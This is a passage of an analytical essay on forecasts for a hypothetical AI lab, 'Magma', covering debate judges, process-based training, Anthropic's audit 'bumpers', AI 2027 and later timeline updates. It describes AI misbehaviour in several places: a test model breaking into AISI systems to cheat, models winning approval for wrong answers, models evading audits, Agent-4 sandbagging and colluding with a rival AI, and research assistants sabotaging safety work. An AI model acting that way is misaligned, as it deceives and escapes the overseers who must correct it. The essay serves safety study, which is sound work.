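The formula for deterrence gives a rough idea of how accurate a judge would need to be, assuming the judge is as likely to clear a deceptive AI as to condemn an honest one. If undetected deception is worth twice as much to the AI as honest work, a suitable penalty can deter it once the judge is right more than 59% of the time. If it is worth a hundred times as much, the judge must be right 91% of the time, and for a million times as much, 99.9%. By that standard, the human judges in these experiments might be good enough to discourage petty cheating in training, but they are nowhere near good enough to discourage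 an AI that could gain enormously from deception, so the authors' doubts are best supported in the most important cases.

The most useful further evidence would come from debates between AIs that had trained hard to beat each other. The questions would need to be far too difficult for the judges, but with answers that researchers could check later. If the judges remained accurate as the debaters became more capable relative to them, Karnofsky's optimism would look much better founded.

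### Is it safer to reward reasoning than results?

Karnofsky likes process-based AI because it removes a reason to tamper with the world. AISI describes a model given a cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. A process-based AI would gain much less from such a break-in than from winning over the person who reads its plan.

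Lifland doubts that convincing the reader is much harder than manipulating events. Magma will want its AIs to do work beyond their supervisors' abilities, so the supervisors will find the reasoning hard to check. If training rewards plans that look good, it will favour plans that look good but aren't. Rewarding the process instead of the outcome does not fix this problem.

The training runs without a critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues illustrate this fairly well. The AI was rewarded for a judge's approval and learned to win approval for wrong answers. This is only indirect evidence, because the judge was a weak AI that assessed the final answer, not a human who assessed each step. It also doesn't refute Karnofsky, whose claim was about tampering with the outside world. An AI trained only on approval gets no extra reward if its plan secretly gives it power, so its bad plans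 may just be poor plans that sound convincing. The danger is greater if the AI has picked up aims of its own, since it could then use a persuasive plan to pursue them.

Lifland also argues that process-based AIs will be much less capable, especially if Magma has to break their thinking into small steps that humans can check, an approach called factored cognition. He thinks no team of a million chess players rated 1500, a typical club standard, could beat one player rated 2800, which is about world-champion level. He says that when he forecasts or plays strategy games, much of his thinking seems to be intuition that he couldn't break into parts. He also notes that researchers have often tried to build explicit reasoning into AI, but bigger models with more data have then done better.

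The chess example proves less than it seems to. The million club players have to find the best move, whereas Magma's supervisors only have to judge an answer that a more capable AI has already found and explained. Judging is easier, but not by much when the grandmaster's honest explanation is that the position feels better.

Later progress partly supports Lifland's view. Writing out long chains of thought has made even today's most advanced models more capable, which he did not expect of explicit reasoning. But developers train these models mainly on whether they reach the right answer, not on whether a human approves of each step. Elasky and colleagues note that AI now rivals the best humans where a computer can check the result, but lags in work such as creative writing and experiment design, where training relies on human or AI ratings. Such work may also just be harder to learn. In the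 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training on correct answers gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%, less than five points higher than training on a weak judge's approval. Relying on the judge therefore lowered accuracy, but not by the huge amount Lifland feared, at least when the judge doesn't insist on following every step.

Supervisors may also have less reasoning to look at. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Magma could still reward such a model for a clear and sensible explanation, but the explanation might have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

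To test the disagreement, researchers could train one copy of a model on results and another on human approval of its plans, then give both the same chances to tamper. They would need to compare how capable each copy was, how often it tampered, and how much harm came from bad plans that reviewers had approved. Repeating the test with less and less expert reviewers would show whether the copy trained on approval stayed safer as its abilities surpassed those of its reviewers.

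## The forecasts, and Lifland's thinking up to AI 2027 and since

Karnofsky doesn't explain how these measures would add up to an ambitiously value-aligned AI. Magma would try many methods, test the results and keep whatever seemed to work. Lifland and Charlotte call a solution "hacky" if it comes from this kind of trial and error and nobody has a theory of why it works. They say they are confused and sceptical about whether a hacky solution could succeed, and these doubts partly explain Lifland's low forecast for Magma.

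### Trial and error, with or without a theory

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has compared alignment to aiming a rocket at the Moon without understanding gravity. Launching more rockets would not help much, because the engineers would not know how to interpret their misses. The authors share some of this intuition but are more hopeful that experiments can lead to a theory. They suggest that Magma design its experiments with that aim and use its AIs to help alignment researchers.

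Their model is the Wright brothers, who made the first sustained, powered flights under control, though they did not invent the aeroplane. As the authors understand it, the Wrights combined trial and error with a search for deeper insight into the problem of control. The brothers studied existing work on aeronautics, built a wind tunnel to get better data, and flew each new glider as a kite first. They also thought hard about particular failures, such as adverse yaw, in which an aircraft's nose swings the wrong way as it banks into a turn.

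The Wrights flew before physicists had a satisfactory theory of lift, so this history could support a more optimistic reading. But a glider's failures are easy to see, while an AI that plays the training game may look like a success until it is too powerful to correct. Magma would learn little from the tests such an AI passed.

In 2023, Karnofsky made a case for muddling through, an idea he called "success without dignity". He saw a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if alignment research stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He thought AIs of roughly human ability might be easy to make safe. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, so a little reinforcement might be enough to make it act that way. Such an AI might also find it too hard to fool its supervisor, even if the audits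 were basic.

Safe AIs would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe AIs might find an alignment method that needs few resources and works on stronger AIs, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments act. They might also fix so many security vulnerabilities that people could contain even very capable AIs. Karnofsky compares these imperfect efforts to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria.

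One of Lifland's reasons for hope was that the best models of the time had learned mostly from text, with very little reinforcement learning. He considered this relatively safe but guessed that it would change. That reason is weaker now, because developers train their best models heavily by rewarding results, which gives an AI more opportunities to be rewarded for tricks.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a procedure for muddling through. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic would train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it with half a dozen or so largely independent methods, such as reading its internal state and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turned up a warning sign, staff would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, change the training and try again. They would release the model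 once the warning signs had stopped, and keep monitoring it.

Anthropic expects to have only a couple of years before AI can do much of the work of AI research, and does not expect a reliable theory of alignment by then. It predicts that its understanding will look more like today's machine learning than today's aerospace engineering. It also points out that each round of retraining favours models that evade the audits, so a model that finally passes may do so only because it is good at evading them. Anthropic thinks it might repeat the procedure thousands of times without much harm if it had excellent versions of all the methods, but that a handful of rounds could be too many if it had only two or three methods and some bad luck.

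Anthropic says it has seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any misalignment that escaped every test would be missing from the record. Anthropic limits the proposal to AIs of about human-expert level, and expects its assumptions to start failing for AIs that reason much better than people. It hopes AIs will be doing much of the safety work by then.

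The disagreement with Lifland and Charlotte is narrower than it first appears, because they accept that a hacky method could help Magma reach a more principled one. The bumpers might produce the AI researchers who would look for that method. But Lifland doesn't expect hacky methods to be enough by themselves.

### Two forecasts for Magma

Lifland gives Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He gets there by adding up four ways in which Magma might achieve ambitious value alignment:

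| Path | Chance |
|---|---|
| Conceptual or theoretical insights that nobody has foreseen | 10% |
| Something like agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent with goals | 5% |
| A hacky solution that turns out to work fully, such as debate with some interpretability and adversarial training | 5% |
| Using AIs to scale up interpretability, then "retargeting the search" | 5% |

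Magma would retarget the search by finding the part of an AI that represents human values and the part that searches for good plans, then pointing the search at that representation.

Adding the numbers assumes that only one path can succeed. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 23%, so the assumption makes little difference. The total depends more on the individual figures, which Lifland calls very rough. He also says he might be significantly more pessimistic about a less careful company or one with less than six months to spare.

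Charlotte's forecast is 56%. Charlotte first gives a 10–60% chance that AIs will be intent-aligned by default, meaning that they will try to do what their operators want without months of special alignment work. In favour of this, Charlotte mentions that dogs are obedient and that AIs may not be agents with goals. The evidence against it is that AI systems in 2022 were not intent-aligned and that most training does not reward intent alignment.

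If AIs are not aligned by default, Charlotte gives Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants. With them, it has a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem, and without them only 10%. Using the middle of each range, Magma fixes the problem 40% of the time, and the total is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 61%

The difference from 56% probably comes from Guesstimate, the tool Charlotte used, which by default treats a range of positive numbers as skewed towards the low end. With that skew, the same inputs give about 56%.

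Lifland also gives a range of 10–50%, and Charlotte gives one of 42–78%. Each is 90% confident that their estimate would fall within their range after a few months of full-time thought. The ranges overlap only between 42% and 50%.

Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the kind of alignment each person treats as sufficient. Lifland is more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need ambitious value alignment. Charlotte assumes for simplicity that intent alignment is enough, without necessarily believing it. If Charlotte's forecast for intent alignment is right, but Magma gets from there to ambitious alignment only 45% of the time, the overall chance of success is 25%, the same as Lifland's. The two could therefore agree about how hard it is to get an obedient AI and still give very different forecasts.

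Charlotte's calculation also has no term for inaction risk, the risk that a competitor's AI causes the catastrophe even if Magma's AI does exactly what its operators want. Lifland does consider this risk, and thinks attackers will probably have the advantage over defenders. He expects Magma to extend the period of low risk by a few years at most, although AIs might do the equivalent of thousands or even millions of person-years of alignment research in that time. He guesses that Karnofsky would put the chance of success at roughly 50%, and attributes his own lower estimate to being more pessimistic about defence, hacky solutions, and deterring deception.

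### How much difference more effort would make

The authors also estimate what would happen if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They measure the loss as a share of the original chance of success. If the risk of catastrophe rose from 20% to 25%, for example, the chance of success would fall from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%. They care more about what doubling the effort would do, but found it easier to imagine halving it.

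Lifland estimates a loss of 3% (range 0.5–10%), and Charlotte estimates 0.4% (range 0.1–2%). If these losses are applied to their forecasts for Magma, halving the effort would lower the chance of success by about 0.75 percentage points on Lifland's estimate and 0.2 on Charlotte's.

Charlotte is therefore more optimistic about the outcome but less optimistic about influencing it. These views are consistent because about half of Charlotte's 56% comes from cases in which AIs are aligned by default. Charlotte also doesn't adjust for the field's small size, reasoning that it has either far too few people or many more than it needs. Lifland thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Writing the post made him slightly more hopeful that effort would help, because a company using AIs to align stronger AIs will need many capable people in the critical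 months. Karnofsky is much more hopeful, arguing that when the outcome could easily go either way, every bit of extra work improves the odds.

### From alignment research to AI 2027

Lifland had been thinking about AI-assisted alignment since at least August 2022, when he posted a discussion of it. That month, Larsen and Lifland (2022) also surveyed the field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They warned that many of their opinions could easily change. The forecasts for Magma similarly come with ranges for how further thought might change them.

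Soon after ChatGPT's release, Lifland told Gooen in *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape* that one of the biggest disagreements in the field was how far AIs could help align stronger ones. Some researchers regard this as an ordinary part of alignment research, while MIRI considers it about the most dangerous job anyone could give an AI. Lifland found it the most promising approach. He wanted researchers to produce the most advanced alignment failures they safely could, then use AIs to help solve them.

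One failure Lifland considered was an AI learning the wrong goal. For example, researchers might train an AI to reach a blue circle in a maze, then put it in a new maze with a red circle and a blue square. Its choice would show whether it had learned to seek the shape or the colour. Lifland wanted tests of whether researchers could predict that choice by examining the AI before it entered the new maze. He said there were "precisely zero good alignment benchmarks" at the time. He was tentatively pessimistic about interpretability unless AIs could scale it up, which is consistent with the 5% he gave that path for Magma.

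In the same interview, he put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 35–40%. This is compatible with giving Magma a 75% chance of failure, because the nearcast assumes that transformative AI is about a year away. The 35–40% figure also covers futures in which it takes decades, leaving more time to prepare.

He also told Gooen that he wanted more people to write detailed stories about how AI might take over. In April 2025 he published one with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and two others. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over its research. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote it because they didn't think there were good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

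Several parts of the Magma scenario reappear in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is ahead of its rivals, uses AIs for alignment research and has an older model, Agent-3, monitor its stronger successor, Agent-4. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. One is that it does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its neural network, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to do worse on purpose.

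OpenBrain's lead is far shorter than Magma's. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and its Chinese rival is only about two months behind when the evidence against Agent-4 comes out. Lifland and Charlotte warned in 2022 that spying might shrink a leading company's lead to less than six months.

AI 2027 adds a rivalry between governments and a detailed account of AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending they do, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which makes a deal with the Chinese AI at humanity's expense. In the other they slow down, and OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read and eventually builds a safe superintelligence. The similarities don't show that the 2022 post shaped the scenario, since five people wrote AI 2027 and many of the ideas were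 already common in the field.

### Lifland's forecasts since 2025

Lifland works on forecasting at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. According to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the scenario's team was highly uncertain in April 2025 about when superintelligence would arrive, and remained so nine months later. They did not mean the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction.

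Lifland's own median forecast for when AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks initially moved later, from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 by November. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then brought forward their dates for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts only slightly.

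The biggest shift came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Ten months earlier, Lifland's median for that milestone had been 2035.

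The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

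That relies heavily on one report. METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the 80% was a guess. But the group's simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, also give dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028. If those dates are right, the nearcast that Karnofsky wrote as a thought experiment roughly describes the situation at the end of 2026.

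Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Lifland now wants governments to provide the time that Magma had to find for itself. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, in an essay it first shared with Axios for *First look* (2026).

Anthropic has since tried a much smaller delay. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

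Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the announcement but estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. He preferred another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop more capable ones. He estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would produce a delay of about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

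Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. This is close to his view of Magma, which had at most two years and, he thought, a 25% chance, but it isn't a new estimate of that chance. On LessWrong, where he posts as elifland, he tells readers that he often changes his mind and doesn't necessarily endorse his past writings.

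### Will AIs do honest work on alignment?

Lifland now calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous". In 2022, all of his most promising paths for Magma depended on a lot of AI help with this research. Charlotte's forecast depends on it less. At the midpoints of Charlotte's ranges, Magma succeeds about 80% of the time with useful AI assistants and about 42% without them.

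An AI that does research might hide its abilities or sabotage the work, as Agent-4 seems to do in AI 2027. Anthropic considers this danger worth addressing soon, because it may have to rely on such AIs for alignment research. If the AI were misaligned, the company using it would at best lose a great deal because it couldn't trust its best tools, and at worst would trust them and miss the sabotage.

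Anthropic proposes an exercise to test whether its audits would catch such a model. Researchers who know every audit would try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If the model gets through, the audits need improving, but if it is caught, the company has only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that the researchers did not try.

If an AI assistant simply did less safety work, Magma could make up the difference with more attempts. If the assistant succeeded half as often as it could, for example, Magma would need about twice as many. More attempts would not make up the difference if the assistant avoided particular problems, because those problems would remain unsolved, or if it gave researchers bad results that looked good.

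Magma could check for poor effort on work it could grade reliably, which would include much of its programming and some of its experiments. Poor effort would be far harder to detect on the unforeseen theoretical insights that make up the largest part of Lifland's 25%, because nobody would know what a full effort should have produced.
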